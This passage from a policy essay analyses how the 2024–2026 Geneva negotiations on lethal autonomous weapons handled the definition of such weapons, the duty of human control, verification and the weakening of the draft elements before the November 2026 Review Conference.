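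That gain takes staff and time, which is roughly the complaint in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). The paper calls it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a requirement of control, and it proposes replacing "control" with "command". Changing the word does not remove the tension, because a commander who wants the full six hours still has to accept the false matches that come with them.

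Even an exact error rate would leave two legal questions open. The 1 per cent covers only recognition errors. If the army were targeting civilian trucks that enemy soldiers had borrowed, the software could identify every truck correctly and the weapon could still hit one that had returned to civilian use. The ICRC points out that such a vehicle is a military objective only while soldiers are using it.

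The other question is how many false matches are acceptable. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon meant for military vehicles when one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. An expected 2.4 false matches seems clearly to fit this description. A one-in-fifty chance of a false match may or may not, and the arithmetic cannot settle it. The ICRC's proposed treaty limits would avoid the question by forbidding both searches, because civilian vehicles are present in each.

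*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a numerical score for human control. It rates how well a state understands a system (weighted 0.25), can predict it (0.25) and can override it (0.30), how much time the state has to intervene (0.10), and how well it can audit the system afterwards (0.10). The paper calls the weights illustrative and reports finding no published study that had worked out weights for this set. If the score is a plain weighted sum, a weapon that leaves no time to intervene could still score 0.90 out of 1 by getting full marks on the other four items. That seems to me the wrong way to combine them. A minimum for each item would make more sense than a total, because an override is useless without time to use it.

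### Who could check

The operator is best placed to check the facts of a particular attack. Before launch, the operator can see the area, the time limit and the target profile, and can find out whether the data link works and how old the latest surveillance is. During a search, the operator may be the only person who can tell that the traffic has changed. But the operator cannot measure the software's error rate and has to trust whoever tested it.

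A national legal review can check that rate. If the software inspects about 300 civilian vehicles and misidentifies none, the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, at least for vehicles, weather and ground like those in the test. They can also check whether the weapon has a working off switch, a self-destruct mechanism and a display that its users understand, but they cannot know who will be on the road on the day of an attack.

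They may also learn less from testing more complex weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva group, warned that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. The ICRC's August working paper urged states to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". That would help, although no set of trials can include every situation a weapon might encounter in a war.

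An investigator with logs can check what people did. Useful records would include the settings at launch, the sensor data behind each target match, what the operator's screen showed and when the operator approved the strike. If the logs showed forty approvals at two seconds each, the investigator would have good reason to suspect rubber-stamping. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) argues that secure records can help prove that armed uncrewed vehicles attacked under human control.

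A state could make changes to its records detectable without publishing them. It could compute a short digital fingerprint of each attack's log and deposit it with an international body straight after the attack. If another state later challenged the attack, inspectors could compare the log with the fingerprint, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the log. This would not prove that the log was accurate in the first place, or that the state had deposited a fingerprint for every attack.

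Human control is hardest for another state to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check using physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for software. Zachary Kallenborn writes in Lawfare that the difficulty of verifying how autonomous systems are used is a major obstacle to restricting them. He suggests examining drones forensically after an attack.

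Some researchers are more hopeful. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have worked on the problem for ICRAC since at least 2013. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they noted that compliance measures depend partly on how hard it is to tell banned systems from permitted ones. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they propose using national intelligence and routine inspections of the places where states develop, make and store remotely operated or nearly autonomous systems. They think this should deter states from cheating on a scale that matters strategically. It might, but states would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret facilities. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019) sets out challenges and possible solutions but does not propose a verification regime.

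Outsiders can check some limits much more easily than others. An exclusion zone works only if the army announces it to ships and aircraft, so other states will know about it too. Inspectors could count a munition's warheads or measure its fuel tank, whose size limits how long it can search. If the time limit were set only in software, an update could remove it. States that wanted limits they could verify might therefore prefer to build them into the hardware, though this would make the weapons less flexible.

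States might also adopt a treaty that nobody verifies. According to Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, so a human control requirement without inspections would be fairly ordinary. But the Uppsala researchers consider agreements without oversight fragile, particularly now that trust between states is deteriorating.

A government can meet several of the requirements with documents alone, by naming a responsible commander, certifying an operator's training and writing a procedure under which a person approves every target. Other requirements depend on how the weapon performs, which observers can check in a test. They can see whether the data link works, whether the munition runs out of fuel on time and whether the seeker passes over 300 civilian vehicles without a false match. Informed approval, which most of the frameworks depend on in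 some form, is harder to check because a careful approval and a careless one can leave the same record of a name, a time and a click.

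## Whether a control duty can do without a definition

Campaigners had proposed a duty of human control partly to avoid arguing over what an autonomous weapon is, but states in Geneva argued over both the definition and the duty. After the expert group's September 2025 session, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition of the weapons and the means of keeping human control over them as key disagreements, and thought the group might not resolve them. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The elements describe the weapons in paragraph 25, before setting out any duty to control them.

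Delegates call this description a "characterisation", and the chair stressed that it was only a working one. The AFP report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text "defining" the weapons. That is fair, because the characterisation functions as a definition. The later paragraphs on judgement and control concern lethal autonomous weapon systems, so they do not cover a weapon outside paragraph 25. The ICRC (2026) called the July draft of the paragraph the "foundation for all subsequent provisions" and urged states not to narrow it.

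### Two years of drafts

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft set of elements at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it until the last night of the talks. Delegates called it the "rolling text". The November 2024 version characterised an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) includes a revision dated 3 September 2025 of the draft's first part, which contained this characterisation, and further suggestions dated the next day.

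The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Its notes added that a weapon stays in the category even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if it can be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects. Under a third note, states may later change the characterisation or exclude certain types of system.

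This was already much closer to the ICRC's definition than to the old British, French or Chinese ones. It did not require a weapon to understand its commander's intent, to learn, or to lack an off switch. But it may have been too broad. When a gunner fires a guided missile at a particular tank, the missile's seeker has to keep recognising the tank until impact, and nobody intervenes. If this means the gunner has set only the "parameters" of the target, many ordinary missiles count as autonomous weapons.

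By the last session, a sentence in the draft dealt with this by excluding a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. The sentence caused so much trouble that on 31 August the chair issued a document of suggestions on paragraph 25 alone, which UNODA (2026) lists among the session's papers. Three days later he circulated a revised draft of the whole report and asked delegates to set paragraph 25 aside while he worked on it (United Nations).

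### The adopted wording

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the final text. States agreed that the weapon is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". "Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", and Sari thinks the change matters. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two might well be "operating together". The chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old and only avoided a term that they understood differently.

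The looser phrase is useful in at least one case. In Article 36's example of a piloted drone connected to a distant targeting computer, neither machine is an autonomous weapon by itself, but the two together could be. Larger networks are a harder case, because one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire, with these roles changing during the battle. Sari points out that the combination of machines that makes up the weapon then changes too, and it may be impossible to know in advance what it will be.

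The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Britain, Norway, Canada and others had asked for the word "can", while Israel and Greece preferred wording about components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage. "To" suggests a purpose, so an owner could claim that its components operate together to patrol a border and are merely able to attack without an operator. Ireland had already warned that a reference to what a system was "designed to" do would open a loophole (United Nations).

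The chair addressed this on 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, by reading out the understandings on which it had proceeded. He said the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. Neither the designer's purpose nor the system's primary function matters, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms (United Nations). Only Türkiye asked to speak, and it did not dispute this. The statement is on the record but is not part of the paragraph, so a government could still try to argue about design later.

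A test of capability is also broad. Sari argues that, read literally, it might include a sensor or a computer as part of an autonomous weapon because either could feed data to one. Parties to Additional Protocol I might then have to review the legality of the sensor or computer as they would a weapon's, and he finds it unclear whether anyone intended that.

The system must also be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had no such condition in its opening sentence. South Korea, Japan, Greece and Israel supported adding "with lethal force". Denmark objected that the law on weapons has no criterion of lethality, and Belgium feared that the wording would exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" ones. New Zealand thought that if lethality was included, states should make clear that it meant what the weapon was capable of, so that a use which only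 caused injury or damage would still count. The chair's statement takes almost exactly this position. Under it, a loitering munition that destroys an empty radar is still a lethal autonomous weapon, because it could have killed a crew.

Finally, all this must be possible "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The December draft specified that the operator does not intervene "in the execution of these tasks", so launching the weapon is not an intervention. Neither version specifies how much a person has to know or do before their involvement counts as an intervention.

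### When people have chosen the target

The exclusion for chosen targets took up much of the first two days of the last session. In one dispute, the chair proposed "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Colombia, Panama and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that the first phrase might let a weapon pick individual targets from a broader category, whereas the second makes clear that a person has determined each one.

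The chair kept his word order and explained that the phrase refers to a grouping determined by the people responsible for the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of target and the system selects which objects to attack within it, the exclusion does not apply. Norway had offered a stricter reading. Under that reading, "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" would count as a group because the tanks share a place and a time, but three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not, even if a person had picked out each of them (United Nations).

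Brazil raised a different problem, that people can choose a target precisely without knowing when or in what surroundings the weapon will strike it. Ireland agreed that the operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer the system runs. To address this, the chair suggested that a system should fall outside the characterisation only if people had determined both the target and "the moment of engagement".

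Most of the delegations that spoke on this point disliked the wording. Israel thought the essential question was who had determined the target, and that when the weapon acted on that decision was irrelevant. Japan doubted that anyone could determine the moment precisely. China said that weapons set off by their targets had existed since the First World War and that their users cannot know the moment beforehand, so the addition would classify many non-autonomous weapons as autonomous. This objection is weaker than it sounds. If China had mines in mind, the exclusion would not have covered most of them anyway, because the people who lay mines do not usually choose a particular ship or vehicle.

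Britain suggested "circumstances" in place of "moment", and the United States suggested "timing of attack". Brazil accepted "circumstances" and was willing to say "attack" instead of "engagement". Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances such as the weather or the enemy's behaviour, and proposed that people should only "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". Brazil rejected this because it would let an owner exclude a weapon by naming a target, however unpredictable the attack. It added that some delegations' remarks had confirmed that they read the exclusion this way. In his statement of 4 September, the chair explained who must have chosen the targets but did not mention moment, timing or circumstances, so the statement does not support reading a time limit into the exclusion.

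### Five weapons

The table applies the adopted opening words and the chair's understanding to five common kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | Within the characterisation? | How an owner might get or stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Missile locked onto a chosen target | No | Choose one target, then let the weapon search for it for days |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Yes, with some doubt if the crew switches it on for one salvo | Describe each salvo as a chosen group |
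| Munition searching an area for a class of target | Yes | Describe the class as an enemy formation |
| Drone that homes in after its operator picks the target | No, unless it can switch to another target | Disable the search mode, or deny that crews use it |
| Software that recommends targets for a person to approve | No, unless the system can also fire without approval | Add an approval button to an autonomous weapon |

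The locked-on missile is the easiest case. The gunner picks a tank and the seeker follows it for a few seconds, which is the situation the exclusion was meant for. A salvo fired at a particular line of tanks is probably excluded too.

The exclusion looks much less reasonable as the time between choosing a target and striking it grows. Suppose an army gives a munition the licence plate number of an enemy general's car and lets it search a city for two days. Norway itself gave a vehicle with a known licence plate as an example of a specific target. Unless timing or circumstances count, the characterisation doesn't cover this munition, and neither do any limits on duration and area that apply to autonomous weapons. Brazil was right to worry about this, because nobody knows who will be in the next lane when the munition finds the car.

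An air-defence gun such as the Phalanx attacks whatever fits its profile of an incoming threat, so the crew choose a class of target and the gun selects the individual objects. Its owner cannot exempt it by saying that it exists to shoot down uncrewed missiles, because primary function does not matter and the same shells could bring down a crewed aircraft. Calling the gun "automatic" does not help either, because the paragraph does not distinguish between automatic and autonomous. The owner has a better argument if the crew see six missiles approaching and switch the gun on for those six, rather than leaving it on all night, because the six look rather like a formation the crew have identified. The owner could also switch to a different design, such as an interceptor that catches small drones in a net, which might fall outside the paragraph because it is hardly capable of killing anyone.

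The Harpy and similar munitions are clearly covered, because their users choose only a class of target. An owner might try to avoid this by changing the order from "rocket launchers of this model" to "the launchers of the enemy's third artillery regiment", a formation that personnel have identified. On Norway's reading, this argument fails once the launchers have dispersed. The chair's wording leaves more room for it, but it should fail there too, because the seeker recognises a shape and cannot tell which regiment a launcher belongs to. If the munition would attack any launcher of that model, the system is choosing within a class however the order is worded. An investigator would therefore learn more from the target profile loaded into the munition than from the order.

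The fourth weapon is a drone whose operator marks a vehicle on a video feed. If jamming cuts the link, the software steers the drone the rest of the way. A person has chosen the target, so the drone falls outside the definition, as the missile does. If the vehicle disappears behind a building, the classification depends on what the software does next. If it aborts the attack, the operator has still chosen the only target, but if it searches for another vehicle of the same type, it is selecting a target itself.

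Many drones could plausibly do both. The paragraph's characterisation depends on what a system can do, but its exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. The same drone could therefore be an autonomous weapon on one flight and not on the next, and the Brimstone missile's status could likewise depend on which of its two modes is used. Rules about how to conduct an attack can accommodate this, but it is awkward for legal reviews and tests, which take place before any attack. It would be sensible to review any drone with a search mode as an autonomous weapon. An owner could answer that its crews always pick the target, or could remove the search mode, though an update might later restore it.

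Software that recommends targets is the most troubling case. SIPRI noted that the characterisation in an earlier draft would not cover decision-support systems of the kind Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The same seems true of the adopted text, because a person intervenes before anything fires. If the software passed its targets straight to a weapon, the text would cover the two operating together.

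An owner can also make this change in the opposite direction, by taking a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself and adding someone like Kakko's person in the box, who must press a button before each shot. The system can no longer engage without a human being, so it appears to fall outside the characterisation. It would then also fall outside the control duty, the rule under which someone could have objected that the person at the button controls nothing. The test of capability helps only if a setting allows the system to skip the button. A lawyer might reply that such a press is not really an "intervention", but the chair's understandings did not address the point. The campaign's 2018 definition had other faults, but it handles this case better than paragraph 25 because it was based on the absence of *meaningful* control and so would have covered this weapon.

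### A duty over every use of force

A general duty to keep human control over all use of force would cover the uninformed person at the button, the two-day search for a general's car, and the recommendation software. Owners could not avoid the duty by describing a weapon differently.

The usual objection to a control duty without a definition is that it is too broad, and the problem goes beyond a few unusual cases. One standard would have to fit a rifle, an artillery shell, a satellite-guided bomb and a Harpy. A standard that required people to be able to call off an attack after launch would forbid ordinary shells, but one loose enough to permit shells might also permit a Harpy. Some measures states discussed for autonomous weapons, such as a cap on the number of engagements or a way to deactivate the weapon, make little sense for a rifle.

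Drafters could make the duty demand more of people who use more independent weapons, but they would then need to define which weapons those are. The exceptions to Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default raise the same problem. Each one has to describe a weapon and a use, and the weapon's owner has an incentive to seek a broad description. A general duty still has the advantage of applying the strict rule to weapons nobody has thought to describe, whereas in Geneva no special rule applies to a weapon that nobody has managed to fit into paragraph 25.

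The Geneva drafts did not take this approach, probably mainly because of the group's mandate. Governments had asked the group for elements of an instrument on emerging technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", using the CCW's existing protocols as an example, and those protocols deal with particular weapons. A duty covering all use of force would also have applied to policing, which is outside the CCW's scope of armed conflict.

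A control duty covering every weapon also had no prospect of consensus, because delegations that would not accept control as a separate legal standard for autonomous weapons were very unlikely to accept it for all their weapons. On 1 September, Türkiye and the United States objected even to a reference to "international law" in the draft's general requirement that states use autonomous weapons lawfully. Türkiye thought this could bring in bodies of law not meant for hostilities, and the American delegate suspected an attempt to give control a legal status it did not have.

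The campaign Stop Killer Robots asked states to work out prohibitions and duties for "a wide scope of systems". It found the characterisation in an earlier rolling text sufficient for this, and recommended leaving further discussion of a definition to treaty negotiations. This position is more modest than proposing a duty that applies whatever the weapon is called, because it keeps a definition but tries to make it broad enough that not much depends on its exact boundaries.

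### What a definition still decides

A definition matters less when it only determines which weapons come under a set of duties. A government that admitted its Harpy was an autonomous weapon would have to scrap it under a ban on such weapons. Under the 2026 elements, that government may keep the Harpy if people can use it lawfully, but it must accept measures on how they use it. The draft prohibitions worked similarly. In the December version, the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects applied only to autonomous weapons, and it made a use unlawful only if nobody could anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires.

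Leaving a weapon out is therefore a worse mistake than including one unnecessarily. If states include a Phalanx gun unnecessarily, its crew have to document limits that they mostly observe already. If they leave out the munition that hunts one car for two days, nobody has to give it a time limit under these rules, although the general law of war still applies. This is a good reason to draw the category widely and worry less about precision. Germany said it preferred a broader characterisation to one that was too narrow. Ireland went further and called the search for a watertight text before negotiations "futile".

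States' behaviour gives this argument some support. Britain had once defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified, but in the last week it proposed keeping "can", one of the words that widened the category. China had described unacceptable weapons in a way that excluded anything with an off switch, but it joined the consensus on a paragraph without that condition. Neither state seems likely to have accepted this wording as the scope of a ban.

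But governments also risked little by agreeing. France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty, and Türkiye stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations. The characterisation can still change, and the same governments will have to agree again before it binds anyone. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November the CCW's parties decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. If they ever negotiate binding limits on duration or area, owners of long-range munitions will have a stronger reason to widen the exclusion for chosen targets.

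Delegations fought hard over that exclusion and over lethality, even with so little at stake. They no longer had to settle whether a weapon was sophisticated enough to be called autonomous, a question that had occupied them for years. Instead, states now have to decide whether people chose the specific target or only a kind of target, and whether what they did before the shot amounts to an intervention. These are questions about control, and states have to answer them before they know whether the control duty applies.

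## What states did with the wording on control, 2024 to 2026

If governments could stretch the meaning of "control" as easily as some had stretched that of "autonomous", the successive Geneva drafts should show it. The chair kept revising the paragraphs on human control from November 2024 to September 2026, and in public meetings delegations explained many of the changes they wanted. The paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so the general statement on control was paragraph 6 of part III in December 2025, paragraph 36 on 1 September 2026 and paragraph 35 two days later.

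### From a ban to five measures

The 2024 draft would have banned the use of an autonomous weapon without "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "context-appropriate" allowed the amount of control to vary, since few people would require as much control over a ship's gun firing at missiles in mid-ocean as over a munition searching a town.

States did not agree on what the phrase required. The chair wrote a background paper on it for the 2025 sessions (listed by Reaching Critical Will), and delegations were still debating the phrase's meaning that September. Supporters of a control duty had long argued that states could agree on the principle before the details, and at the end of the September session 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, 2025).

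The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 no longer contained the ban and stated only that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. The chair had also moved the statement on control from part II, which restated existing law, to part III, which held the prohibitions and requirements (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The statement was still weaker than the ban, which would have made using a weapon without control a violation in itself. Because the December wording treats control as a means of complying with other rules, a government could argue that the lack of control did not matter if an attack broke none of those rules.

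The draft then said that states "should ensure" this judgement and control through five measures, among others:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations
- making sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
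- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person, for example through machine learning during the mission
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The commander who sent a munition to search a farming valley for six hours would have met much of this list. A person had assessed the law, and the munition was limited to a target type, an area and a period of time. It had no data link, but the fourth measure was worded "and/or", so a self-destruct timer would have satisfied it. Protection for the refugees who entered the valley at nine would have depended mainly on the second measure, and on whether the commander could "adequately" anticipate the effects of a six-hour search.

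### The American proposal of March 2026

At the March 2026 session, the United States refused to accept the term "human control". Its delegates said the law requires people to judge attacks but sets no standard of control, and they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella reports that many delegations rejected the new phrase as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

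"Good faith" and "care" describe a person's honesty and diligence, not their ability to control the weapon. A commander who thought hard before launching a munition with no timer or communications link could have shown both. The Pentagon's directive would probably have required more of American forces, but an international text applies to every army, including those without such a directive.

Some of the opposition was to the proposal's reasoning. Pakistan responded to the complaint that "control" is not a term of existing IHL by saying that states should instead ask whether the safeguards deal with new problems. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". During the week, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70.

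The word "control" stayed in the text through the session, and the chair kept it in his next draft. But the United States had made clear that it would not join a consensus on the December wording, and under the group's rules the chair needed its agreement.

### The change of word order

In early August the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because it thought people could easily read the old phrase as a demand for continuous control. The new order also meant that "human" no longer modified "control".

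Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. The British delegate replied, in the United Nations transcript of 1 September, that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that compliance may require. She was surely right, since a fail-safe that shuts a munition down when it leaves its area is a control that works without human action. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text went on to state that humans exercise the control. Panama and Canada took much the same position, with conditions. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

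Nobody in this exchange opposed fail-safes, but a government might claim that a fail-safe is all the control it needs. If a text requires "human control", a critic can ask which person exercised it, but if the text requires "control" and human judgement separately, a government can cite a mechanism for the first and the launch decision for the second. Russia had already told the UN that reliability and checks on component production were acceptable methods of control. The sentence that reassured Greece reduced this risk, but it let people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh feared that "indirectly" would make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

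Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures, by then in paragraph 38, were compulsory. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and thought states should respond according to their circumstances. The ICRC considered every measure necessary. It pointed out that the provisions on limits and deactivation were already mild, since they set no maximum area or time and required only that users be *able* to apply limits and deactivate the weapon.

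An army might have a sound chain of command and well-trained operators but use munitions with no off switch or self-destruct mechanism. It could not comply under the ICRC's reading, but it might under Canada's if the circumstances justified leaving those features out.

The draft before delegates on 1 September also left out the number of engagements, which one measure had mentioned in December. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to put it back. Limits on area and time do not replace a limit on engagements, because a drone carrying twenty small bombs could use all of them within a permitted half hour after a single decision to launch.

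### The last two days

The chair circulated a revised draft of the whole report on the morning of 3 September. He had deleted paragraph 34 of the previous draft, under which states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The elements would still include a provision against using such weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

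Most of the delegations that spoke first could accept this draft. South Korea was generally ready to accept it as it stood. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis", and Brazil called it a landing zone but said that diluting it further would be untenable.

The document was weakened further the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Washington Post, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it in private, after the UN had switched off its cameras and campaigners had been asked to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its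 deadline. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the meeting ended early on the 5th.

Human Rights Watch said the final version no longer referred to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also said the text now covered only IHL instead of all international law. The drafts and public record support most of this, with some qualifications.

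The December draft contains none of the four technical terms: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The chair restored them in 2026, and by 2 September they were in paragraph 40. Pakistan gave the best explanation of their purpose, recorded in the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting. It said that people cannot judge a weapon's expected effects unless its behaviour is predictable, and that their judgement means little unless the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. After an attack, investigators cannot establish who was accountable unless they can trace and explain what the system did. Russia had said earlier in the meeting that it did not understand what these concepts meant in practice and could not accept them undefined, though it was willing to work on definitions.

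The Post also reports that the two delegations removed "predictable" and "reliable", so on this point the final text roughly returned to the December draft. A weaker safeguard remained. When the chair presented the report a week later, they described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations. An army could meet this requirement by knowing that its munition usually attacks launchers and occasionally attacks tractors, even if it could not find out why the munition attacked a particular tractor.

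The December draft included "due regard for ethical considerations" in its first measure, but Human Rights Watch and the Post both report that this phrase was deleted. A commander who follows the final text has to consider the law, but not whether a lawful attack by a machine would be wrong.

Human Rights Watch's point about design and development holds for the general clause, which required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing weapons as well as when using them. Russia had asked on 2 September for the clause's complete removal, calling it superfluous because another paragraph covered legal reviews. Those reviews stayed in the text, and the chair had aligned their wording with Additional Protocol I, which requires a review when a state studies or develops a weapon. So the elements still apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. But reviewers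 assess whether a finished design would be lawful, and engineers would have been expected to build in the means of control from the start under the lost clause.

Human Rights Watch's claim about IHL may go slightly too far. In the chair's summary, control and human judgement ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the convention's preamble. The United States had proposed similar wording, and Britain and Canada supported it. Lawyers often use the phrase to mean IHL, and if that is its meaning here, Human Rights Watch is correct. But Panama and Bangladesh had argued that human rights law also applies during armed conflict, and they could still argue that under this wording.

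The Post also mentions the deletion of a provision that would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Taken literally, the provision would have banned autonomous weapons altogether, since they attack targets that nobody has reviewed. It may instead have been a version of the December clause under which a person assesses the legal obligations raised by the weapon's identification and selection of targets.

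| Change and date | Who sought it | What it permits or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use without judgement and control (2024) becomes a statement that they are "needed" (III.6, 18 December 2025) | The chair's redraft | Use without control may break no rule if the attack is otherwise lawful |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" in place of "human control" (March 2026, not adopted) | United States | Would have allowed a careful launch of a weapon that nobody could limit afterwards |
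| "Human judgement and control" becomes "control and human judgement" (August 2026, adopted) | The chair, with support from Israel, Britain and Singapore | A government may count a technical safeguard as its control |
| Number of engagements missing from the measures (paragraph 38, 1 September 2026) | The chair's redraft; the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt objected | One launch may lead to many strikes |
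| Rule against making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons deleted (former paragraph 34, 3 September 2026) | The chair, because some delegations rejected "shall" | Building or selling a weapon that nobody may use |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability deleted (paragraph 40 on 2 September, 39 on 3 September) | Russia and the United States | Fielding a weapon whose particular choices nobody can explain |
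| Ethical considerations deleted (III.7A in December 2025) | Russia and the United States | Commanders need consider only the law |
| General clause on design and development deleted (III.8 in December, 48 on 2 September, 47 on 3 September) | Russia | Whether engineers must build in the means of control |
| "International law, in particular IHL" becomes "international law applicable in armed conflict" (September 2026) | United States, Britain and Canada | Whether human rights law counts |

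### Türkiye's statement

A few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations. The delegate added that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Türkiye understood "must", wherever it appeared in the text, to reflect only the obligations that a state already had. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on that understanding the paragraph on legal reviews requires nothing of it beyond its other obligations.

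Türkiye also said that the measure against weapons that change their own mission, by then paragraph 36(d), did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection could be a large exception if it includes returning fire, because a drone with standing permission to defend itself might attack a gun crew whom nobody had chosen as a target.

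No other delegation responded, but this is weak evidence that they agreed, because they still had much of the report to finish that night. Türkiye's legal position was also closer to its critics' than it sounds. Like Türkiye, the ICRC says that control over a weapon's effects comes from existing IHL and is not a new standard. They disagree about how much existing law requires, and the adopted text did not settle that.

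### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations, so it asked the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties. At a preparatory meeting the week after the group finished, Austria said another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve any of the outstanding issues. Russia said at the same meeting that the group should remain a forum for discussion, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

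Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Løvold, who followed the talks for a newsletter from the pro-treaty group Lex International, writes that early in the week a clear majority backed a much-discussed proposal for a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted it within a year.

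Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". During the last night the majority gave up the commitment to a protocol, and then left open whether the instrument would be binding. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase close to the start of the convention's full title, "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Both had been removed by half past three.

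The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The UN secretary-general had wanted a legally binding agreement in the year of the conference.

News reports differ on who was responsible. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition, as Løvold does. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. While the talks were still running, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) described Russia as one of several countries that were stalling. The JURIST and Stanciuc accounts are compatible, since Løvold describes both governments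 weakening the text during the week but reports only Russian objections from the final hours.

### Stretching or ordinary compromise

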